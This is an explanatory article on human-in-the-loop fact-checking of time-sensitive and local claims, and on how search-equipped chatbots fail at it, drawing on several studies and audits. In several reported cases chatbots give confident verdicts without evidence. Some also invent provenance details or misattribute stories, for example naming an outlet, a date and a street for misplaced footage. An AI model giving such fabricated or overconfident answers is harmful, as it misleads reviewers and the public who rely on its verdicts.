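# Human-in-the-loop fact-checking of breaking and local claims

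## How a claim is checked and where people fit in

Fact-checking means finding out whether a public claim is true and publishing the answer with the evidence. A claim is a statement about the world that evidence could show to be true or false. The published finding on it is a verdict, such as supported, refuted or not enough evidence. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026), the yearly count by the Duke Reporters' Lab, lists 437 active fact-checking projects in 116 countries. These projects face far more material than they can read. The monitoring software of Full Fact, a British charity, processes about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday (Full Fact, *How AI can help fact checkers*, 2025). Many organisations therefore combine software with reviewers, the professionals or volunteers who check, approve or reject a verdict. This combination is usually called "human-in-the-loop". The hard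 cases for this approach are claims about events still in progress and claims that only people in one place can settle.

### The steps of a check

Professional fact-checkers work in nine stages, according to *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026): monitor, select, match, construct, gather, adjudicate, justify, correct and intervene. Automated systems cover fewer stages. They usually detect claims, match them against earlier checks, retrieve evidence, predict a verdict and write a short explanation. CheckThat!, an academic competition for such systems, now also includes a task to generate the full article that a fact-checker would publish (*DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, 2026).

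An invented claim illustrates the steps. At 8:10 on a weekday morning, someone posts in a town's Facebook group that "the bridge at Millford has collapsed".

A person or a program has to notice the post first. Full Fact's software monitors newspapers, television, radio, online video, social media and the record of the UK Parliament, and it can transcribe debates live. This kind of monitoring will probably miss a post in a small group, so a fact-checker may well first learn of it from a resident who forwards it.

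The next step is to decide whether to check the claim at all. *The state of human-centered NLP technology for fact-checking* (Das, Liu and colleagues, 2023) splits this decision into four questions: whether there is a claim, whether anyone could verify it, whether it is worth checking, and whether a trusted source has already checked it. "Reggae is the most soulful genre of music" fails the first question because it is an opinion. A statement about what somebody ate yesterday is a claim, but usually the only evidence is that person's word. The Millford post is a verifiable claim, and it is worth checking because ambulances may take a needless detour if it is false and drivers need to know at once if it is true. It can be hard to judge this early whether a claim is verifiable, since that depends on evidence nobody has looked for yet. *ContextClaim* (2026) therefore proposes a small search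 at this stage to see whether a check is possible. Reviewers still cannot take every remaining claim, so someone must rank them by importance, a step called triage.

Software can then look for an earlier check of the same claim, a step called claim matching. Full Fact's tool turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. On its own, this method often confused different people or places, so the team added a component that recognises names and then trained a further model to estimate how likely a match is. These additions were necessary because software could match a claim that the bridge at Millford has collapsed to an old article refuting the same claim about Milford. Even an old article about the right bridge would concern a different day. With a bad match, the software would issue an outdated denial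 within seconds.

Before gathering evidence, a professional fact-checker establishes exactly what the claim means. If the claim is that a bridge in Millford collapsed, the checker asks which Millford and which bridge it refers to, and whether "collapsed" covers a bridge that the county has shut because of a crack. Some software rewrites a sentence so that it can stand alone, but Kekatos and colleagues found that this leaves unspecified the period, the measure and the other details that make a claim checkable. They list clarifying the claim as a step largely absent from automated fact-checking.

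Retrieval is the search for evidence. Software searches web pages and databases. People do too, but they also make phone calls and often ask whoever made the claim to respond. For a photograph, they try to establish its provenance, source, date, location and motivation. The ethnographer Lucas Graves, whose work Kekatos and colleagues draw on, found that fact-checkers mostly reach a verdict by checking whether a claim agrees with accepted sources, rather than by comparing it directly with the world. This works for a claim about last year's unemployment rate, but at ten past eight there are no accepted sources about the bridge, and a person on the river bank is a better source than any archive.

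Suppose that by 8:40 the county has not answered, and the only photograph turns out to show a bridge in another country. The evidence neither supports nor refutes the claim, and a checker can say so in a provisional verdict, a dated finding that sets out the evidence so far and will change as more arrives. The verdict should include its sources. Under the code of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), the profession's main standards body, checkers should give enough detail for readers to repeat the check. At 9:15 the county confirms that a lorry has hit the parapet and that police have closed the bridge, which is still standing. The checker changes the verdict to "refuted" and adds a note about the closure. People who saw the earlier version need to hear about the change.

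Fact-checking organisations make such corrections by hand, dozens of times a year, and automated pipelines barely address them. *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society* (Stremlau, Mota and Gonzalez, 2026) summarises a study of European fact-checkers which found that correction practice depends more on each organisation's culture than on shared norms. Such uneven practice is a poor basis for handling claims whose first verdict will almost certainly need revision.

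### Time-sensitive claims and local claims

A time-sensitive claim is about an event so recent that the evidence on it is still arriving or changing. A local claim is one whose best evidence lies with the people, records or media of one place or language. A claim can have one of these properties without the other. "The central bank cut its interest rate ten minutes ago" is time-sensitive but hardly local, because the bank publishes its decision worldwide. "Millford's bridge opened in 1931" is a local claim that isn't time-sensitive, since the evidence may be a paper file in the county archive that hasn't changed in decades.

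Das and colleagues give three questions about evidence that help distinguish time-sensitive claims from local ones: whether enough of it exists, whether the public can get it, and whether a machine can process its format. Time-sensitive claims tend to have too little evidence, while the evidence for local claims tends to be hard to get or in the wrong format. These problems need different remedies, since waiting a few hours often fixes the shortage for a time-sensitive claim but doesn't make a paper file easier to get or process.

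Claims are often both breaking and local, because most events happen in a particular place. For the first hour or so, witnesses, the local police and perhaps one radio station hold the evidence about a collapse, a shooting or a flood. If the event is big enough, national media arrive and the claim then becomes less local, but a minor event may never attract them. In the first days of January 2025, PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, checked a false Facebook claim that "a second attack in New Orleans has been uncovered" and that police were searching. Only people close to the search could have quickly settled whether the claim was true.

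The same batch held a trickier case, a viral image of a child whom police had supposedly "found" in Semmes, Alabama, in Wayne County, West Virginia, and in Baldwin County, Georgia. A fact-checker who compares the three versions can recognize the hoax without calling the local police, although each version on its own seems to need that call. In this case, matching claims across places is more useful than local knowledge.

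### How a language model with search reaches a verdict

A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to produce a likely continuation of the text it is given. Its training text stops at a date called the training cutoff. Without other help, a model asked about Millford can draw only on what people wrote about the bridge before that date, so it has no information about this morning. A search engine fills part of this gap by finding current pages and giving the model their text, which it uses to write its answer.

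Altoe, Pinto and Pinto (2025), in *Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild*, built a system in which every stage is visible. A model first turns the claim into ten yes-or-no questions, five based on the assumption that the claim is true and five on the assumption that it is false. For a claim that Wisconsin was the last state to start paying a federal unemployment benefit, the questions include whether it was last and whether records show a state that began later. The system searches the web for each question and takes the top ten pages, so it can use up to a hundred pages per claim. It summarises the pages and has a model answer each question "yes", "no" or "unverified" from the summaries alone. A small statistical classifier then takes the counts of those answers, six numbers in all, and picks one of six labels from "true" down to "pants-on-fire". Finally,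 a model writes the article.

Two details matter for a claim like the Millford one. First, the classifier has no label for "not enough evidence", so it cannot abstain, that is, decline to give a verdict because the evidence is too thin. If all ten answers come back "unverified", as they well might at ten past eight, the system still has to pick a degree of truth. Second, the search accepts only pages from the day of the claim or earlier. This is an attempt to restrict the system to point-in-time evidence, meaning evidence that was already public when someone made or checked the claim. A daily cutoff is fine for a politician's statement about last year's budget, but for the bridge it would let the system use an evening news report to judge a post from that morning.

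A model may also do well on old claims simply because the answers were in its training data. The models in this system had a training cutoff of 31 October 2023, so Altoe and colleagues tested the system on 37 false claims from after that date. Its score was within 2% of its score on their main political test set. They treat this as a good indication rather than proof, since the sample contained no true claims.

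Newer systems let the model choose its own searches and continue until it has enough information. They work in much the same order and still depend on pages that somebody has already written. The training cutoff also still matters, because the model interprets new pages using older background knowledge. If the county replaced the bridge after the cutoff, the model may apply this morning's news to the old bridge.

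### Where a person can stand

In most automated systems, people only receive the verdict, and *Althea* (2026) criticizes the whole line of research for this. There are at least five other points where people can take part, and they catch different mistakes at each.

People can choose which claims to check. An editor who knows that Millford's only hospital is across the river will move a post with twelve shares to the top of the list. The editor cannot select a claim that never reached the list, and cannot affect errors in later steps unless people do those steps too. At Full Fact, software ranks claims and identifies repeats, while fact-checkers research, write and review. In February 2025 the charity wrote that it never asks a model whether a claim is true.

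People can also supply evidence. This is the only role that adds to the evidence everyone else uses, and it may matter most for local claims. If a claim is about a bridge, for example, a resident can photograph the bridge. But residents make mistakes, and some lie, so their evidence needs checking too. They also have no control over how the software interprets what they send.

A reviewer who must approve every verdict before publication can stop one that is about the wrong Millford or rests on an old photograph. But this protection depends on what the reviewer can find out. Someone who reads the software's summary and has no time to call the county has no more information than the software had. Kekatos and colleagues add that a typical automated verdict does not record which document settled the question, so "the confident mistakes look exactly like the correct answers". Requiring approval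 also creates a queue, and it does not recover claims that the software dropped earlier.

Auditing a sample of verdicts after publication removes the queue for review, but the public will already have read any errors the reviewers find. Reviewers can find patterns this way, such as a system that keeps mixing up towns with similar names, though they will miss most one-off errors. If they draw one verdict in twenty at random, they have a 5% chance of catching a single bad verdict. Their chance of catching at least one example of a fault is about 40% if it affects ten verdicts and about 92% if it affects fifty.

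Finally, people can handle appeals. The person appealing has a motive to object and often has evidence the system lacked. Appeals work badly when a wrong verdict has no obvious victim. For example, if the software wrongly confirms that the bridge is down, the person who posted the claim has no reason to appeal.

### Who runs these systems

Most fact-checking organisations are small nonprofits or parts of news companies. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026) draws on survey responses from 141 organisations in 71 countries, collected in February 2026. Of these, 60.3% were nonprofits and 34.8% were for-profit media, and 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees. Just over half had built AI tools into their work, mostly for research and translation. About 73% expected AI to play a supporting role over the next three years, and the share expecting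 it to take the lead had fallen from 12.9% to 5.8%. Ryan notes that local newsrooms in Connecticut, North Dakota and San José have also begun to produce short yes-or-no "fact briefs" for Gigafact, a US project.

Some organisations also run tip lines, which are phone numbers or accounts that people forward suspicious messages to. They bring in messages from private chats, which monitoring software cannot access. Meedan's *Check*, a widely used tip-line program, powered 58 of them in 2025, in 34 languages and dialects. Schenk (2024) explains in *Lead Stories Launches Fact Checking Tipline on WhatsApp* that software at the US fact-checker searches for an existing check while the tip also goes to reporters. Shahi and Hale (2025), in *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections*, studied 580 tips in English, Hindi and Telugu, of which around 66% were out of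 scope or lacked enough information for a verdict. They found that fact-checkers generally needed a couple of days to debunk a new claim. Practitioners, however, tell researchers that a check has little effect on a false story after the first few hours.

Fact-checking has changed most on social media platforms, which have the largest audiences. From 2016, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, paid independent fact-checkers in the United States to rate posts, and it showed posts they rated false to fewer people. People could appeal against a rating or correct the post. On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would end this arrangement (Sanders and Catalanello, 2025, *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact*), and PPC Land gives 7 April as its last day. Meta replaced it with Community Notes, in which volunteers write and rate short corrections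 and the corrected posts are not penalized.

Volunteers do not seem to check the same posts as professional fact-checkers. The news outlet Indicator found notes on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as it did under the old programme, and that its notes need time to become established. Both figures can be right if volunteers mostly annotate posts that professionals would not have picked. Meta's count is therefore little evidence that notes are reaching the claims that professionals judged worth checking.

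Meta's professional fact-checking programme continues outside the United States for now. In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries as a step towards replacing fact-checkers there, but gave no timeline, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, objects in its *Statement on Meta’s Community Notes testing in 16 Latin American countries* (2026) that notes often rely on fact-checks, so closing the professional programme could weaken the notes too. By contrast, in Europe, Meta and TikTok agreed under pressure from the European Union to fact-check misinformation about the border of Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in August in *Meta and TikTok agree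 to fact-check border content after Ceuta tragedy*. A surge there in July had left nearly 100 people dead.

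## Why automated checks fail while an event is unfolding

A system that checks claims about an event in progress can fail because nobody has published the evidence yet, the first reports are wrong, the model relies on outdated knowledge, or it mistakes old footage for new. Models often give a firm answer in these situations. Abstaining would be unhelpful, but it would not mislead anyone.

### Evidence that nobody has published yet

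In August 2026 Full Fact described a trial that shows how chatbots answer questions about a claim shortly before a fact check of it is published. From February, its reporters wrote neutral questions about claims they were checking and put them to chatbots just before and again after publishing their articles. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4.

One question was about an AI-generated picture presented as a cabin window from a real Ryanair flight on which a passenger was nearly sucked out. Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all classified the picture as genuine before publication but gave the correct answer afterward.

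The chatbots most likely changed their answers because the article supplied the missing evidence, since they often cited Full Fact when they did so. The trial can't prove this for any single claim, because other pages may have appeared in the meantime and a chatbot may answer the same question differently on another day. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) supports this explanation more broadly. It cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Those conditions are often present in the first hours of an event.

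### Early reports that are wrong

Sometimes a search does find pages about the event, but the pages are wrong. NewsGuard (2025), a company that tracks online falsehoods, tested 11 chatbots on false claims from the news in June 2025, the month of the Israel-Iran war. The false claim that the chatbots repeated most widely was that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown into Iran to support the government. Of the 330 responses that month, 28% contained false information, 12% gave no answer and 60% refuted the claim being tested.

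NewsGuard's *June 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) attributes the high share of false answers that month to a surge of breaking news. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports that false answers fell to 20% and refutations rose to 75%. This fits the explanation, but NewsGuard chose new claims each month, so the June claims may have been harder.

Official sources can also mislead early on. In February and March 2020 the US Surgeon General discouraged the public from buying and wearing masks, and officials later reversed the advice. A checker who relied on that guidance could have reached a verdict that the same officials would contradict within months.

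Newer evidence isn't automatically better either. In *CAAFC*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) gave three models fresh search results for the 500 claims in AVeriTeC, a standard test set. All three models contradicted the recorded verdict on 57 claims, which the researchers attribute to outdated evidence or missing context in the test set. One example is the claim that the Surgeon General "previously said" masks were not effective for the public. The test set labeled it true, but the models labeled it false after receiving search results about the reversal of that advice. The reversal doesn't change what the Surgeon General said earlier, so the old verdict looks right. A system therefore has to determine which date a claim refers to before using the latest page to judge it.

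### Outdated knowledge

Full Fact asked Grok 4 whether Keir Starmer had banned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, from the UK. Grok correctly answered that he hadn't, but falsely quoted Mamdani as saying that the UK had "lost its moral compass". After Full Fact published its article, Grok's answer no longer included the quote, but wrongly stated that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. The model was probably trained on text about the city from before Mamdani took office in January 2026.

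Search does not reliably fix this, because some models still give the wrong answer when they have correct evidence in front of them. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models. They collected 3,995 true claims about events from 2024 and 2025, all later than the models' training cutoffs. They kept only claims that the models got wrong unaided, then supplied correct evidence. Phi-4 still gave the wrong answer for 75% of the claims, Gemini 2.5 Flash for 74%, Mistral-7B for 64%, GPT-4o-mini for 44%, DeepSeek-v3 for 43%, Qwen3-32B for 11% and Llama3-8B for 3%.

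In the other half of the experiment, the researchers took claims that the models had judged correctly and supplied falsified evidence. Llama3-8B, which seems the best choice for fresh news based on the first half, kept only 30% of the correct answers it had given consistently without evidence, while DeepSeek-v3 kept 72%. Llama3-8B apparently accepts most of the evidence it is given, so it would also accept a wrong early report. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had so often resisted correct news, kept 56%, so its resistance to new events did not protect it much against false ones.

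Anyone choosing a model for breaking news needs both measurements. These particular figures will probably not carry over to newer models, since within the Llama 3 family the 70B version balanced the two demands far better than the smaller ones. (The number gives the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it adjusts during training.)

### Old footage taken for new

Old photographs and videos often circulate again when something similar happens. Full Fact asked chatbots about a video of the September 2025 "Unite the Kingdom" march that people were sharing as footage of the May 2026 march. All three Gemini models and ChatGPT 5 accepted the later date.

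During the US-Israel war with Iran, Grok 4 misidentified a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia as a fire in Tel Aviv amid Iranian missile attacks. It also mistook a fire near Glasgow Central Station for a missile strike on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT 5 placed the Glasgow fire in Tel Aviv too, but claimed that the Israeli outlet N12 had first posted the footage on 26 October 2024 and that it showed a residential building on Corkidi Street. This may be the most dangerous of these answers for a reviewer because it names an outlet, a date and a street, as a careful provenance check would.

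Models also make the reverse mistake of rejecting real footage. Full Fact had earlier found that Grok misidentified a video of a Unite the Kingdom crowd, shared by London's Metropolitan Police, as footage of a 2020 anti-lockdown protest. Gemini 3.1 Pro misclassified real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. Making a model more likely to reject dramatic footage would therefore prevent some errors but cause others.

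OpenAI objected that Full Fact's prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. If a model could not open the video, its mistake was describing footage it had never processed, and better image analysis would not have helped. An operator can at least rule out this cause by giving the model the file.

### Firm answers without evidence

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tests whether models abstain when they lack relevant evidence. For 300 claims, the researchers replaced the relevant evidence with passages that belonged to other claims. A model with 9 billion parameters still reached a verdict on 43 of the claims, or 14%. When the researchers added a second model to audit the quotations behind each verdict, the system still certified 38 verdicts, or 25 when the models were assigned to the roles differently. The drop from 43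 to 38 could be due to chance. Every certified verdict relied on a quotation from a passage that belonged to a different claim. Requiring a quotation therefore gives limited protection, because a model may misjudge what the quotation is about.

The habit matters most where people ask for verdicts in public. Indicator reports that X users asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, to fact-check other posts in 447,083 posts between March and September 2025. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined such requests from January and February 2026. Across 24,439 posts, Grok rated 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to judge only 2.1%. About 30% of its answers named or linked a source, while 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches.

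Not all of these posts concerned breaking news, so we can't tell how many Grok should have declined. Still, 2.1% is far below the share of tips that Shahi and Hale found unratable in India, though people may send different material to a tip line. In Grok's favour, Wack and Warren cite a study of 188 posts in which Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, close to the 59.3% agreement among the fact-checkers themselves. But that is an average over all kinds of posts, and results could still be poor in the first hour of an event.

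NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares the ten leading chatbots of August 2024 with those of August 2025. The share of questions they did not answer fell from 31% to zero, while false answers rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard attributes this to web search, which let chatbots answer questions they had previously declined. The figures imply that correct refutations also rose, from 51% to 65%, slightly less than the rise in false answers. A person looking for a starting point might accept more false answers in return for more correct ones, but an organisation that publishes verdicts under its own name probably shouldn't.

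By January 2026 the rate of false answers was lower, at just over 28% for 11 chatbots including ChatGPT-5.2, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). That test used only ten false claims.

### The LiveFact test

Most tests of automated fact-checking give the model all the evidence at once. In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead built a test in which the correct answer depends on the date. They collected 25,064 search results, about 34 per event, on 737 events from the "World" section of Google News in November 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini then wrote 4,392 claims, divided almost equally between real, fake and "ambiguous", meaning the evidence cannot settle them.

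Xu and colleagues sorted the search results into three sets. The first contains only what was online three days before the headline's date, the second what was online by the end of that date, and the third what was online three days after it. The test has two modes. In the first, the correct answer is always the claim's final status. In the second, the correct answer is "ambiguous" if reviewers decided that an expert could not judge the claim from that set, even if the claim later proved true. Only the second mode measures abstention. In the first mode, the best model reached only 56% on the earliest set, and the researchers regard high scores there as a sign of guessing.

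With the earliest set, 3,698 of the 4,392 claims were undecidable. A program that always answered "ambiguous" would be right 84% of the time, more often than any of the 18 models in the main comparison. But it would be useless, because it would never identify the 694 claims that were already decidable.

Averaging F1 scores across labels penalizes a model that always answers "ambiguous". For each label, precision (P) is the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of claims deserving the label that receive it. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high. LiveFact computes F1 separately for "real", "fake" and "ambiguous" and takes the plain average, so the rare labels count as much as the common one. Always answering "ambiguous" gives a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 1 for that label, so its F1 is 0.91. The other two labels each have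 an F1 of zero, which brings the average down to 0.30.

The table gives percentage scores for the mode that rewards abstention. The first row follows from the label counts, and the others are measured.

| Model | Accuracy, 3 days before | Accuracy, headline day | Accuracy, 3 days after | F1, 3 days before | F1, headline day | F1, 3 days after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "ambiguous" | 84.2 | 36.4 | 33.9 | 30.5 | 17.8 | 16.9 |
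| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 23.7 | 66.9 | 69.4 | 33.5 | 62.3 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 78.7 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 60.3 | 46.9 | 45.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.8 | 71.5 | 71.9 | 60.9 | 69.7 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 66.7 | 79.5 | 82.0 | 54.5 | 79.6 | 81.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.7 | 76.3 | 77.3 | 64.2 | 78.3 | 79.6 |

Before the event, Llama-3.3-70B was right on about 1,041 claims. Even if all of those were undecidable claims that it correctly left open, it gave unwarranted verdicts on at least 2,657 others, or 72% of the undecidable claims. GPT-5.2 made about 847 mistakes of all kinds, so its share of unwarranted verdicts was at most 23%. It also had the highest F1 of any model on this set, so it was not just answering "ambiguous" to everything. Once the day's news was available, the gap in accuracy between the two models shrank from 57 points to 9. Llama-3.3-70B judges claims tolerably well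 when it has evidence, and its main weakness is that it still gives verdicts when evidence is missing.

The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B shows nearly the opposite pattern. It seems to abstain appropriately before the event, but it is right only half the time on the headline day. An operator who tested only abstention might choose it without noticing that low accuracy.

### How far LiveFact represents breaking news

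Xu and colleagues describe LiveFact as a simulation of the "fog of war", but its earliest set of evidence predates the event, so an answer of "ambiguous" there means only that the future can't be predicted. At Millford at 8:40, by contrast, the event has happened and there is a little evidence, some of it misleading. LiveFact has no evidence set for this stage. Its second set covers the whole day of the headline, because web pages often give only a date and the researchers feared that finer cutoffs would let in later information.

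The claims also differ from most rumours because the model that wrote them was given all the evidence, including reports from after the event, and wrote many of the "ambiguous" ones so that ordinary reporting could not settle them. One says that China delayed a spacecraft docking by 45 minutes to fit the schedule of state television. Waiting three days doesn't help to establish a hidden motive, although a phone call can settle whether a bridge is standing. The evidence consists of page titles, source names and dates without the articles, and it comes mainly from English-language coverage of world news. A system that reads full local reports could score higher, and one that works in a poorly covered language could score much lower.

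Accuracy changed little after the headline day, which may be the most useful result for an operator. Over the next three days, GPT-5.2 gained one point and Qwen3-235B gained two and a half, while DeepSeek-V3.1 lost one. This is because the later evidence settled few additional claims. The number that reviewers labeled undecidable fell by 2,100 between the first set and the second, but only by another 109 between the second and the third. This suggests that most of the evidence on widely covered events arrives the same day, and that waiting until the evening to give a verdict would often be enough. But LiveFact includes only events that were already trending on Google News, so it has no data on how long evidence takes to appear for an accident that only one radio station covers.

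### Errors that survive the fact-check

If missing evidence were the whole problem, chatbots would stop making an error once a fact-check was online. Full Fact's trial shows that they often do, but not always. In its first five months the charity listed 39 major errors, 33 from before its articles appeared and six from after. Five of the later six repeated an earlier mistake:

- Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still accepted an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission.
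- Gemini 3.1 Pro still called the footage of the Emirati market fire AI-generated.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro also still dated the old march to May 2026.
- Grok 4 still accepted an AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest.
- Grok 4 also still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant.

The sixth was Grok's new error about Mamdani.

Full Fact doesn't establish why these errors persisted. The search may have missed the article, or the model may have read it and kept its first answer, as Gemini 2.5 Flash often did in the experiment by Sun and colleagues. These two failures need different fixes, so an operator should log which pages the system retrieved for each verdict.

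The 39 errors also can't be converted into an error rate, because Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked. Google complained that Full Fact had used outdated Gemini models through a developer channel, and said that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a retest. The first point is fair for the 2.5 models. The retest is weak evidence of what the website would have answered on the day, because Google ran it after Full Fact had contacted the company, when articles refuting the claims were already online.

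### Why chatbots did better against foreign propaganda

A test by NPR and NewsGuard, also published in August 2026, had more favourable results. It used 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each one, the researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading question that assumed the falsehood was true. In mid-July they put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, each with web access. NPR names the products but not the model versions.

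The chatbots refuted the narratives about three-quarters of the time. To count as a refutation, an answer had to challenge the falsehood at the beginning, analyse it accurately and reach the correct conclusion. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had shelled in June, all six chatbots rejected the premise. The chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results. NPR counted a search as a failure when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both.

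This is compatible with Full Fact's findings, because the two tests were run at different stages of fact-checking. NewsGuard had already researched and refuted all 15 narratives, some of which were months old, so a chatbot with search had a good chance of finding reliable evidence. Full Fact asked its first questions before its own article existed. Many of its questions were also about where an image or video came from, while NPR graded the central factual statements of a story. Together, the tests suggest that chatbots can often find and repeat an existing refutation but are much less dependable when there isn't one yet.

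Even in the easier setting, about a quarter of the answers failed. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The chatbot mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR also applied a fairly lenient standard, since it did not check every sentence. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a stricter count by the company Forum AI, in which nearly 36% of answers about elections from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok had at least one factual error.

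The newest models named in these tests are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and developers have since released stronger ones. Better models may well abstain more sensibly, date footage more accurately and replace outdated information more readily. But they still can't retrieve a page that nobody has written, so evidence will remain scarce in the first hours of an event.

NPR asked its questions only in English, and its result does not extend to every language or product. NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots in English and Mandarin on false claims from Chinese state media and pro-China accounts, and concluded that Mandarin speakers are far more likely to encounter the falsehoods. Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) describes a separate test in which seven Chinese chatbots failed to refute such claims 53% of the time.

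## Why automated checks fail on local claims

The evidence on a local claim may have existed for years somewhere search engines do not reach, so waiting seldom helps. When software cannot find that evidence, it tends to use a page on a similar subject instead.

### How one source replaces another

Suppose someone claims that Millford's council has cut its budget for salting icy roads by 7%. The council's minutes give the figure, and the town's weekly newspaper reported it, but a search can still miss both. The minutes may exist only on paper. The newspaper may keep its articles behind a paywall, or its website may be so obscure that the search engine has never added its pages to its index. The newspaper may also block the crawlers that collect pages for search engines and AI companies, usually with a robots.txt file, which lists pages they should not visit. If the article is in a language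 that the search engine handles poorly, it may rank too low to be passed to the model.

The search will still return something, such as a national article that matches most of the words in the claim and reports that councils have cut these budgets by an average of 12%. The model reads the article correctly, compares 12% with 7% and refutes the claim. However, its evidence is about councils in general, and the claim is about one council. A reviewer may find this error harder to spot than a made-up quotation because the link works and the page contains the number. The model may also not mention that it relied on a substitute source. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes chatbots answering from such substitutes with little or no sign that the source had changed.

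### An audit in six languages

The most detailed measurement of this problem comes from Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected the top articles from six regional services of BBC News: US & Canada, Arabic, Afrique (in French), Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Local journalists write for these services, so the articles are not translations of an English original. Gemini 3 Flash turned each day's articles into 25 multiple-choice questions per service, each about a detail such as a figure, a place or a quotation. Six chatbots with web search each answered all 2,100 questions, giving 12,600 answers.

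Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. These scores are high for news that was only hours old, so recency does not seem to be much of an obstacle once a large outlet has published the answer.

The chatbots' average accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% for five of the services, but 79.3% for Hindi. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi. Even without GPT-4o mini, the error rate was about 16% in Hindi, compared with 5–8% elsewhere.

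Retrieval seems to explain the chatbots' lower scores in Hindi. With search switched off, they could still infer or guess nearly 60% of the Hindi answers from the five options, about as many as in English. Turning search on raised GPT-5's score by 31 points in English but by only 15 in Hindi. Poor Hindi is an unlikely explanation, since the chatbots wrote and reasoned in it competently. The problem also isn't common to all languages other than English, because scores in the other four were within 2.4 percentage points of the English score.

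Subject matter explains part of the gap. BBC Hindi carries more local, transport and education stories, and the chatbots did worse on these topics in every region, which suggests that local subjects are harder in any language. Suzgun and colleagues treat subject matter as a confounding factor in their comparison of languages, and they still found a Hindi gap when they compared education stories alone. They also sent all their queries from servers in the United States, which may have brought up more English pages than a newsroom in Delhi would get.

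Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8% of cases the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough, and in 32.7% it had answered from a related source with different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading the right source. These shares are approximate because all three models agreed on just 54.5% of the errors. Failed searches were concentrated in questions about very local details. In Hindi, these questions were often about village incidents, local administration or remarks by people the English-language media had barely covered. Answers drawn from a related source made up a slightly larger share of the errors on the French-language African service than in Hindi.

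### Seven per cent or ten

One question in Hindi asked what share of the world's merchant mariners are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%. A chatbot instead found an English-language shipping site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%.

The English figure covers a different scope and period, so the two sources may not contradict each other. If a fact-checking system receives the claim "7% of the world's merchant mariners are Indian" and finds only the shipping site, it will probably refute the claim and include a working link as proof. A reviewer can catch the mistake by asking which workers and which year each figure covers. Other substitutions in the audit were similar. In one, a chatbot answered a question about all imports with a figure for crude oil imports.

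The example also shows a limit of the audit. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the BBC article, even when the article had rounded a number. One article gave the length of the border between India and Bangladesh as 2,500 miles, while the usual figure is 4,096 km, or about 2,545 miles. A chatbot that gave the usual figure was marked wrong. Some of the recorded errors are therefore disagreements between sources rather than false statements.

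The chatbots' citations are consistent with English sources displacing Hindi ones, but don't prove it. English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions, with 3.1% of citations, while Aaj Tak, the leading outlet that publishes mainly in Hindi, had 2.2%. The gap is small, and the citations were spread very widely across sites.

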